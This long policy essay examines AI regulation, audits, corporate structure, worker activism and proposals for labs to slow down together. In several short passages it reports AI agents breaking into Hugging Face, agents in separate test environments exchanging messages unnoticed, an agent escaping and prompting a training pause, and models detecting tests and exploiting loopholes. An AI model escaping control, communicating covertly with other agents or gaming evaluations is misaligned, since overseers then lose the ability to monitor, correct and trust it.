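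The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These requests and questions don't yet show that any model has become safer.

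SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or follow the plan. The developer decides how strict the plan is, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Federal law could still displace SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law without an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the federal position in June as uncertain while states and cities were passing more rules.

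### Incident reports and licences

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. After recording the Australian Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the agency concerned. A 15-day limit would have roughly halved that delay, but SB 53 probably didn't cover the breach, because most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe on a similar scale. It does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if nobody gets hurt. Even if the law had covered the breach, OpenAI's report would have gone to California, not Australia.

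So the law leaves out many near misses, which make aviation reporting useful. California keeps incident reports confidential, but companies, unlike pilots, get no immunity in return for reporting. In Europe too, reports go to a body that can fine the company. Regulators may therefore hear mainly about incidents that were going to become public anyway. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, and also describes new channels through which the public, companies that build on a model and insiders can complain to the AI Office.

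Licensing is stricter, because a company must satisfy a public authority before it acts. Drug makers have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. By contrast, under SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, a developer can release a model without permission, and the authorities can intervene later.

A company can avoid a permit requirement by moving to a state without one, as Uber did with its self-driving cars. In December 2016 it put them on the road in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg there. A permit requirement might not have prevented the crash, but an official who had to approve the tests could have asked for a safety plan, which Uber's self-driving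 division didn't have.

Licensing depends on a reliable test, and AI has no agreed one. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Licensing also favours large companies that can afford the process, and a regulator that wrongly refuses a useful product rarely hears from the people the product would have helped. Licensing makes most sense where a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible.

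### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to make companies audit their algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how people of different sexes and races fare. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so an employer can report 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

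For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might. After the researchers checked the results and emailed the employers, the final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

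Nobody can tell whether this was mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. So two employers could use identical software and only one would have to audit it. An employer with no audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

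The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, while a bad audit could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. One company told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. This may be a small success for the law, although nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replaced the software were fairer.

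The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) also found few audits in a broader search. The researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The city kept no central register, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

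Gerchick and colleagues also show how missing data can make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose that another 30 men and 20 women applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that 20 of these men and 2 of these women advanced. Including them, 70 of 130 men (54%) and 42 of 120 women (35%) would have advanced, so the true impact ratio would be 0.65 instead of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a failure of the four-fifths rule.

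The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It also made too little use of the city's own technology experts.

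The agency accepted most of the recommendations and has since gained a tougher commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before investigators contact them. Law firms have an interest in warning clients about enforcement, so the paper is better evidence of the agency's new capacity than of results.

Local Law 144 is therefore better evidence about badly designed audits than about audits in general. Other states have drawn different lessons from it. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whatever documents they publish. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not audits. Courts there will be able to consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers an incentive to test that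 is missing from New York's law.

### Does anyone act on what audits and disclosures reveal?

Even a thorough audit achieves little if the company ignores it. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation hadn't implemented. This figure includes any auditor who had a recommendation ignored, even one who had seen 49 of 50 adopted. Still, it shows that companies often feel free to refuse, which is unsurprising when they commissioned the audit themselves and no regulator will follow it up.

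Publishing information can change behaviour if outsiders can compare companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones. Emissions are easier to compare than AI risks, though, because everyone can measure them in tonnes.

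Saeri and colleagues studied what companies say about AI without such a rule. They examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 others drawn at random from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% didn't acknowledge any of 24 AI risks, and neither did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The companies that did mention risks mostly chose familiar ones, above all discrimination. None of the top 100 acknowledged that developers might race at the expense of safety or that AI might concentrate power in a few hands, although experts had rated both among the most severe risks.

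A company may manage a risk without writing about it, so leaving it out of a report doesn't prove neglect. Some leading AI labs also aren't in the study because they aren't publicly listed. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some action on AI risks, but usually too vaguely to tell which risk it was for, so these descriptions don't prove much either. The pattern still suggests that voluntary reports are a poor source on structural causes. A company can admit that its software might discriminate and promise to fix it, but admitting that it is in a dangerous race would invite questions about its whole strategy.

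### Paperwork, capture and old rules

The most common objection to preventive rules is that companies will produce documents and change nothing else. New York's experience supports this objection, and Deng and colleagues ask regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of correct procedure. Possible remedies include regulating the result, as Illinois does, and letting regulators examine the system themselves, as the AI Office can.

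A further remedy is to stop companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more honestly, and their factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI because bias is harder to measure than pollution, but this is some of the best evidence that the design of an audit affects how much harm occurs.

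Another worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, sometimes through lobbying and sometimes because only the industry understands the technology. Both influences are visible in AI. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped New York's definition of a hiring tool, which lets employers decide whether the law applies. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In aviation, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

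Regulators can reduce this dependence by hiring their own specialists, limiting moves between the agency and the industry, and giving other groups a formal role. The AI Act sets up an independent scientific panel and an advisory forum. The forum's members recently elected one co-chair to represent commercial interests and another to represent everyone else. Having someone check the regulator also helps. Without the Comptroller, New Yorkers might still believe that only one of those 32 companies had a problem. Regulators also need money and staff, and here much of Europe is behind. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for the AI Act, although the deadline was August 2025.

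Rules can also become outdated as technology changes. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Legislators can partly address this problem by making some details easy to change. Without a new law, the Commission can revise the amount of computing power that triggers the AI Act's strictest duties, and a California agency has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

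A more ambitious answer is to set a goal, such as keeping catastrophic risks low, and let each company decide how to meet it. Such a rule stays useful for a long time, but it gives companies the sort of discretion that weakened Local Law 144. It needs a regulator with enough expertise to reject a bad plan. A fixed rule suits a small agency better, even though legislators will have to rewrite it more often.

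### Rules for harms that no single product causes

Most of these instruments examine one product or one company at a time. A bias audit can show that a hiring tool rejects too many women, and an incident report can describe a break-in. But the lender in Zhang and Hosoi's model would pass an audit of its approval rates while the gap between rich and poor borrowers kept growing. A milder penalty for late payment would slow that growth, but that would mean changing credit-reporting rules, which apply equally to banks that don't use AI.

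Industry-wide rules work better against races because they change the payoffs for every lab at once. The AI Act applies to all developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Whether it deters them depends on how the expected fine compares with the profit from breaking the rules. Suppose a lab with a turnover of 20 billion euros could earn 400 million more by skipping required tests. The maximum fine is 600 million, but if the AI Office catches only one such lab in four, the expected fine is at most 150 million and skipping the tests is still profitable. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so that threat may matter more than the fine. SB 53 is weaker against races because each lab sets its own limits. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 would allow this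 as long as OpenAI publicly explained the change.

Some diffuse harms pass through a few large companies, so a rule for those companies can address them. No single campaign is responsible for what political micro-targeting does to public debate, but most of the advertisements appear on a handful of platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on elections and to undergo independent audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites the act as an example of a law that mandates audits. Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has allowed online political advertisers to target people with personal data only with their explicit consent, and has banned profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. No such rule was in place after Cambridge Analytica, and regulators can enforce this one without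 tracing the damage to one advertiser. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed the targeting but also a cheap way for small parties to reach voters.

The maize forecast has no such bottleneck. Even if an auditor confirmed that the model was accurate and the company had documented it properly, prices would still rise when growers held back their crops. Agriculture and trade ministries decide on grain reserves and export bans, and an AI regulator has no authority over those ministries.

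## Would changing who controls AI address the causes?

Rules like the EU's AI Act let companies decide what to build and then try to limit the harm. Some critics think this leaves the main cause in place, because the same few companies still own the data, the computing power and the most capable models. These critics want to change who decides what gets built.

In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) makes the philosophical case for changing who controls AI, arguing that AI ethics has largely ignored power. Companies train their systems on what millions of people write, post and click, usually without asking or paying them. Each person's part may be harmless or even fun, so the damage shows up only when we look at everybody's behaviour together. Mühlhoff compares people who miss this to someone who denies that there is a gender pay gap because each woman earns a competitive wage.

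He wants ethicists to ask who profits from a system, who gains power through it and who has no say before they make moral judgements and political proposals. Otherwise, he thinks, researchers who measure the fairness of algorithms are doing the industry's work for free. He thinks even "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, should be about aligning companies, which means regulating them democratically.

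These are good questions that few companies' published guidelines address. But Mühlhoff acknowledges that he is writing for sympathetic readers, and in his concluding manifesto he says little about which institutions would do better. He also relies on democratic states to check corporate power, which is awkward when the state is the customer, as it was in the best-known revolt by AI workers.

### Google and Project Maven

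Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in it. Google employees then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). Google described the work as "non-offensive", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*.

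*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 employees signed the petition and a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, said that the company wouldn't renew the Maven contract, and an email to the petitioners added that it would "not pursue similar DoD contracts" (Bloomberg News, *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts*, 2018). A week later Google published its AI principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with armed forces in other ways, and it planned to continue with Maven until the contract ran out in 2019.

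The protest changed what Google did, which few individual objections inside technology companies have achieved. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Palantir became the most prominent of them.

Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) quotes the explanation from two senior executives, who wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

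In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000, but this time the company went ahead. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports several explanations from current and former staff: layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, many employees hadn't heard about the contract, and organising was harder because Google had closed its internal social network and many mailing lists after Maven.

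Google's position in the market had changed too. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the order in court. A Google executive who wanted to refuse in 2026 therefore had good reason to expect serious consequences, and to think a rival would do the work anyway. With only two protests to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference came from staff having less power and how much from Google's changed market position.

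Green writes that the most notable improvements in technology have come from collective action by workers, activists, journalists and scholars. Maven fits his claim, but it also shows how easily a company can take back a promise made under pressure.

### From petitions to contracts

A collective agreement is harder for an employer to take back because breaking it can have legal consequences. Google DeepMind's staff in Britain are trying to get one. Fortune (2026) reported in May that 98% of voting members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind supported a bid for recognition, though this is little evidence of what colleagues outside the union thought. Google turned down the request and offered talks through ACAS, the public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

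On 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot whose result Google would have to respect (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). The staff want Google to restore its weapons pledge. They also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026)). The vote had not yet taken place at the beginning of December.

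Hollywood's screenwriters have a contract that limits the use of AI. About 11,500 of them went on strike for 148 days from May 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios had to disclose any AI-written material they gave a writer, and they couldn't use it to reduce the writer's credit or rights. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

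The contract took away one reason for a studio to generate a bad script and hire a writer cheaply to fix it, but it didn't guarantee anyone work. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, because of the strike and a drop in the number of shows studios were making. Nobody has shown how many jobs or credits the AI terms saved.

A more basic objection is that unions bargain for their members. The writers protected their own credits, but a patient whom a health algorithm passes over has no one to represent them in such negotiations. Supporters can reply that workers often know about a danger before anyone else, and that a right to refuse unethical work would also protect outsiders. This seems right about engineers who object to a weapon. It is less convincing when employees own shares in their company and stand to become rich if it grows quickly, as OpenAI's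 employees did in 2023.

### Can a company's legal form hold it back?

An AI company's founders can also try to limit commercial pressure through its legal structure. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors normally have to put shareholders first. Directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance shareholders' returns against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI and Anthropic use this form and have added further controls.

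| Company | Who chooses the directors | What the directors must consider |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Delaware company** | Shareholders | Mainly the shareholders' interests |
| **Public benefit corporation** | Shareholders | Shareholders, other people affected and the stated public benefit |
| **OpenAI since October 2025** | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The same three things, but only the company's mission when the question concerns safety or security |
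| **Anthropic, by its 2023 design** | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share of the seats grows to a majority | The same three things |

The balancing duty is weak by itself. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, so members of the public can't use it when the company harms them. The duty mostly protects directors who already want to put safety ahead of profit.

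OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that could take investment, with a cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no fiduciary duty to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with it.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove Altman, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. The employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had lost their seats.

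The crisis shows that formal control gives a board little power if the staff and an investor can rebuild the company somewhere else. It is weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would end, because a law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. If they had tried to stop a dangerous model and had explained why, some employees might have taken their side.

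In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. When OpenAI restructured that October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring also removed the cap on profits. A safety committee under the nonprofit can halt a release. Investors gained a good deal from these changes, and the nonprofit kept its control largely because public officials insisted.

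The evidence from the first year under the new structure is mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, describes what happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. One team had noticed agents from separate test environments exchanging messages as early as May, but nobody understood what it meant. Employees made many of the important decisions during testing, long before there was a release for a committee to halt. But OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". A company can evidently stop, though one with an ordinary structure might have done the same after such a scare.

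Anthropic's trust has not faced a test like the 2023 crisis. Under its 2023 design, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they can choose directors without considering their own returns. Critics point out that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but investors are most likely to think it has gone wrong when the trustees' decisions cost them a lot of money.

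OpenAI and Anthropic were both public benefit corporations when they gave opposite answers to the Pentagon's terms. The comparison is rough, but their shared legal form can't explain the difference. It may still have made refusal easier for leaders already inclined to refuse.

### Public models

A government could also pay to develop AI models, so that researchers and small organisations don't depend on a few companies. Switzerland has done this. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they trained on a public supercomputer in Lugano. Anyone can download it, and its makers also published the training code and documented the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages and is about 40% non-English.

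Branford and Kraft argued that English-heavy benchmarks give commercial developers less reason to serve speakers of other languages, but a public institution can serve them anyway. Apertus also shows that a public team can train a large model and publish how it was done. Outsiders need that information to check a system properly.

Apertus hasn't shown that public provision changes how private companies behave. It was well behind the best commercial models when it was released. Its makers trained it on about 4,000 chips, while Elon Musk's xAI had around 200,000 in one cluster. A hospital that wants the most capable system will still rent one from a large company. The usual reply is that many public services don't need the most capable system, and that even a modest alternative gives a buyer something to bargain with. This is plausible, but to confirm it we would need to see hospitals or schools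 winning better terms.

Since 2024, the United States' National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers free access to computing power, some of it donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers who rely on these donations may hesitate to criticise the companies.

### More companies or fewer?

Antitrust law, which protects competition, can reduce private power without the government building anything. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in web search. A year later he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for the Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. These remedies should make it easier for a new AI assistant to reach users, though it is too early to say whether one has.

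More competition could make AI less safe. In Gan's three-lab race, each lab takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. If regulators split every lab in two, each of the six would take into account only a sixth. A single lab would take all of the danger into account and could spend as long as it liked on testing.

This is one reason some people prefer a few large private developers. A handful of labs is also easier to inspect and protect from thieves. Large private companies can raise far more money than most public bodies, and investors bear the loss if a project fails. So far the most capable models have come from such companies. Supporters can add that government control wouldn't necessarily lead to gentler uses of AI, since the Pentagon wanted Maven.

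Some of these arguments conflict. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent concentrated power. If that is right, the rivalry that makes private development productive also makes it less safe. But a lone lab would have more power to lobby against rules and no competitor to lose customers to if its product was bad, so its caution would depend on the people who ran it.

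The tension is smaller if regulators are selective. Banning exclusive deals or stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models would help start-ups that build applications, without creating another lab at the frontier. These start-ups are mostly not racing to train the largest models. Splitting up the leading labs is much harder to defend without a common safety rule that binds all the resulting companies.

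Another option is to leave control where it is and share the profits. According to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*, OpenAI has suggested that the US government tax profits from AI and create a wealth fund. This could greatly help people who lose income to AI, but it would do little for someone who objects to being watched or targeted, because the people who control AI now would still decide what to build.

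### Asking the public

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, and admitted that it didn't yet know how. A citizens' assembly is one method. Organisers choose members by lot to roughly match the population. The members, who don't have to win an election or please investors, hear from experts, discuss the question over several meetings and make recommendations.

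In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. Their recommendations were not binding. Experience with citizens' assemblies on other subjects suggests that the government's response matters most. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. The government called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but he and parliament then weakened many of them.

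One experiment shows that public input can at least change a model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The researchers then trained a model on the results. It showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. The public affected the model, but Anthropic had chosen the question, and nobody asked the participants whether to build the next model.

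Assembly members can question specialists, which deals fairly well with the worry that ordinary people don't understand the technology. Much of what they would decide is also not technical. An expert may be able to estimate the chance that a new system causes a disaster, but can't tell everyone else how much of that risk to accept for the sake of better medicine. The more serious objection is that an assembly has no power of its own, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to wait for an assembly's decision.

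### Agreeing on how fast to go

The labs could agree to slow down together. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees had signed a statement asking for the means to do this, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder points out that the statement didn't call for a pause, and that the signatories disagreed about many things.

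In November, Pachocki suggested a way to measure progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, included it in a formal proposal. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

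The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as if there were eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss. If perplexity falls from 8 to 7, the loss falls from about 2.08 to 1.95. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would be a score that labs promise not to go below until they have the safeguards.

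Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

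That leaves a loophole, because a model's loss is determined in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well, to teach it skills such as writing code. Two models that start this second stage with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do by the end. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore obey it and put all its spare computing power into the second stage. Loss also depends on the text used for the test, since a tax form is easier to predict than a poem, so the labs would at least need to use the same text.

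A better measure alone wouldn't make the agreement work. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. A promise with no penalty doesn't change labs' incentive to race. OpenAI has also said it wants to build an automated AI researcher, which The Decoder found an awkward fit with the company's calls for coordinated slowing.

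Checking is probably the easier gap to fill, because it has already begun. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. But competition between companies limits what evaluators can publish. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

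An agreement could also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, and good intentions are not always a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Labs would face much less legal risk with a government's permission, and a government could add the missing penalties.

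An American permission requirement wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which is the most common objection to slowing down. One answer is an agreement between states, with inspectors who track the specialised chips that large training runs need. No such agreement exists, but states have limited a profitable technology before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join, and every country eventually did. Unlike AI labs, though, the chemical companies could sell substitutes.

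## Does a structural view excuse the individual?

Treaties, audits and company boards work above the level of any one engineer, so someone who builds harmful systems could agree with every structural critic and carry on as before. They could blame the system for the harm, but that would be no better an excuse than blaming the algorithm.

In *Excuses, excuses* (2025), Tricia Griffin, an ethicist at Maastricht University, and her colleagues argue that companies depend on AI developers but don't treat them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. They consider the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum described alongside what developers say about their work. They conclude that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but have no strong professional community to examine their choices.

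Griffin interviewed more than 40 developers for her PhD, according to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. In 40 of these interviews, 17 developers said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a live system to investigate a possible harm, 13 could only refer the problem to a manager, and 7 couldn't intervene (she didn't ask the other three). People who agree to talk about ethics may not be typical, but most of this group had some power. They didn't always notice when they were using it. One developer described balancing a measure of safety against a measure of fairness. Such a choice may decide who gets a loan, even though it can feel like a technical adjustment.

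Griffin thinks courts should hold companies or their chief executives legally responsible, not programmers, but that developers should have to explain the choices they made. Her example is the Dutch child benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021 after officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. She points out that somebody had set the parameters that made single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names look suspicious, yet nobody thought to include the developers in the public debate. Ministers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by blaming a programmer. But the developers might have been able to say who asked for those parameters and whether anyone objected, and an inquiry into the structural causes would also need that information.

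In *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin (2024) also argues that good character isn't enough, naming obstacles much like those that engineers and ethics staff described, including incentives that favour profit and prestige. Brian Boyd writes from a different tradition in The New Atlantis' *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*. He agrees with Catholic and classical liberal writers that AI needs virtuous programmers, but adds that those programmers need employers who welcome moral judgement. He says OpenAI pushed out many of the programmers who shared its original ideals.

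### What do experts owe the rest of us?

Griffin notes that the ACM's code gives computing professionals a "special responsibility" to provide objective and credible evaluations. The usual justification is that experts know things other people can't easily find out, and that many of them are able to act on what they know. For example, a patient can't inspect the software that ranks her for treatment, so she depends on experts to do it.

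The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should consider what would happen if they were wrong, and ask for stronger evidence when a mistake would do more damage. Her argument extends to AI engineers. An engineer testing a film recommender might accept a 5% chance of having missed a serious fault. That chance is far too high if she is testing whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and she shouldn't call the model safe just because her manager needs an answer by Friday.

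What experts owe is less clear when a system works as intended and still does harm. An engineer may design a news feed to keep people reading, and succeed, while its users gradually stop seeing views they disagree with. She can say that she didn't foresee this, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether she could have. Experts arguably have a duty to make some effort to foresee such harm, including by asking colleagues who know more about the effects on society. The profession as a whole can probably see problems that a programmer who writes one small part of the feed may miss.

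A duty to warn doesn't give experts a right to decide. If engineers quietly built their own political values into a news feed, the public would have exchanged one unaccountable group for another. For the same reason, we should be wary of what Griffin calls malicious compliance, in which a developer deliberately does a bad job or claims an unethical request is technically impossible. This may prevent a harm and is safer for the developer than openly refusing, but it hides the objection from anyone who might have learned from it, and the next developer may do what the manager asked.

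### Four people and one release

How much we can ask of someone depends a great deal on their position, as Young's grounds of power and privilege imply. Suppose a lab's tests show, two weeks before a launch, that its new model helps users break into computer networks more often than the lab's safety plan allows.

The junior engineer who ran the tests can't postpone the launch, but she can report the result accurately, keep a record and make sure the right people have seen it. If her right to stay in the country depends on her job, it would be harsh to blame her for not resigning in public. Her position is a much weaker excuse for changing the numbers if her manager asks her to. Refusing to falsify a result is a smaller demand than stopping a launch, and other people's safety depends on the result being accurate.

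A senior researcher with job offers from three other labs has more options than the junior engineer. He can refuse to approve the tests, put his objection in writing and ask to speak to the board. Losing this job would do him relatively little harm, so competition between labs excuses him less. It is harder to say whether he should leave, because his replacement might care less about safety. It would make sense for him to use his influence first, preferably with colleagues, since the protest over Project Maven succeeded only because thousands of people joined it.

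The executive who approves the release can stop it. She may lose customers to a rival if she does, which helps explain a decision to go ahead. That pressure excuses her only if waiting would have cost the company a great deal and the risk to other people was small. Unlike most of the others, she also has a duty to stop the company from lobbying against a rule that would make every lab wait.

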